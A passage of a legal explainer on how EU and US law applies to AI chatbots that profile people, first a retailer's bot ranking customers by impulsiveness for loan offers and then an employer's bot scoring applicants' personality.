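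Whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies depends largely on the harm. A €3,000 loan at 20 per cent a year, repaid monthly over three years, costs about €1,010 in interest. A customer with savings may barely notice this, but someone with other debts could fall behind on the rent. The retailer can't judge the harm by the average customer's finances if its program selects people who are bad at resisting offers.

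Impulsiveness isn't one of the vulnerabilities listed in the AI Act, but the European Commission says that being over-indebted can count as a specific economic situation. If the chatbot also looks for customers with heavy debts, both bans could be relevant.

Using the score to refuse credit or raise the interest rate may also count as prohibited social scoring. The Commission gives the example of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone gets a housing loan. Credit scores based on income, expenses and other relevant financial circumstances remain legal. Under new EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders must also tell people when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer.

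California treats offering a loan as advertising, so its rules on automated decisions don't apply until a program decides whether to grant the loan. But federal law bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, which include taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. A lender accused of this would have trouble explaining a database that ranks customers by impulsiveness. The retailer should drop this use, because telling customers about it would defeat its purpose, and keeping it secret would probably make it illegal in Europe.

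### An employer's interview bot

If an employer wants a bot to interview applicants and score their conscientiousness, consent is a poor legal basis in the EU, because people who want the job may not feel free to refuse. The employer would need another basis and would have to show that the scores are relevant to the work.

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply if the bot rejects people by itself, and probably also if a manager almost always follows its scores. If 200 people apply and the bot rejects the 100 with the lowest scores, some of those rejections will be mistakes. With a bot as accurate as the GPT-4 chatbot that probed for personality throughout the conversation, about 35 of the rejected applicants would be in the upper half by their own questionnaire answers. A manager who reviews only the 100 who passed would not see them.

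The AI Act classes the bot as a high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not those that profile people. From 2 December 2027, the developer will have to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Under the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, a system already on the market by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a bot in 2026 should therefore write these safeguards into the contract instead of waiting for the law.

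The EU already bans employers from using AI to track their staff's emotions, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports, and the European Commission applies this ban to job applicants as well. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as a voice or face, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It therefore applies to a bot that listens for nervousness, but not to one that reads typed answers for signs of conscientiousness.

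In the United States, what the law requires of employers depends on the state and the type of interview. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain which characteristics the AI evaluates and get their consent. California's rules will require notice before a program makes or largely makes a hiring decision. Some employers will be able to refuse to let applicants opt out, but only if the program works for its stated purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

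Scores for neuroticism carry an additional risk. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a personality test designed to detect mental illness was a medical examination under disability law. Employers generally can't require medical examinations before making a job offer, so a bot that screens applicants for signs of anxiety or depression could be illegal even if they all consent. A structured interview about the work avoids this problem and gives the employer more relevant evidence.
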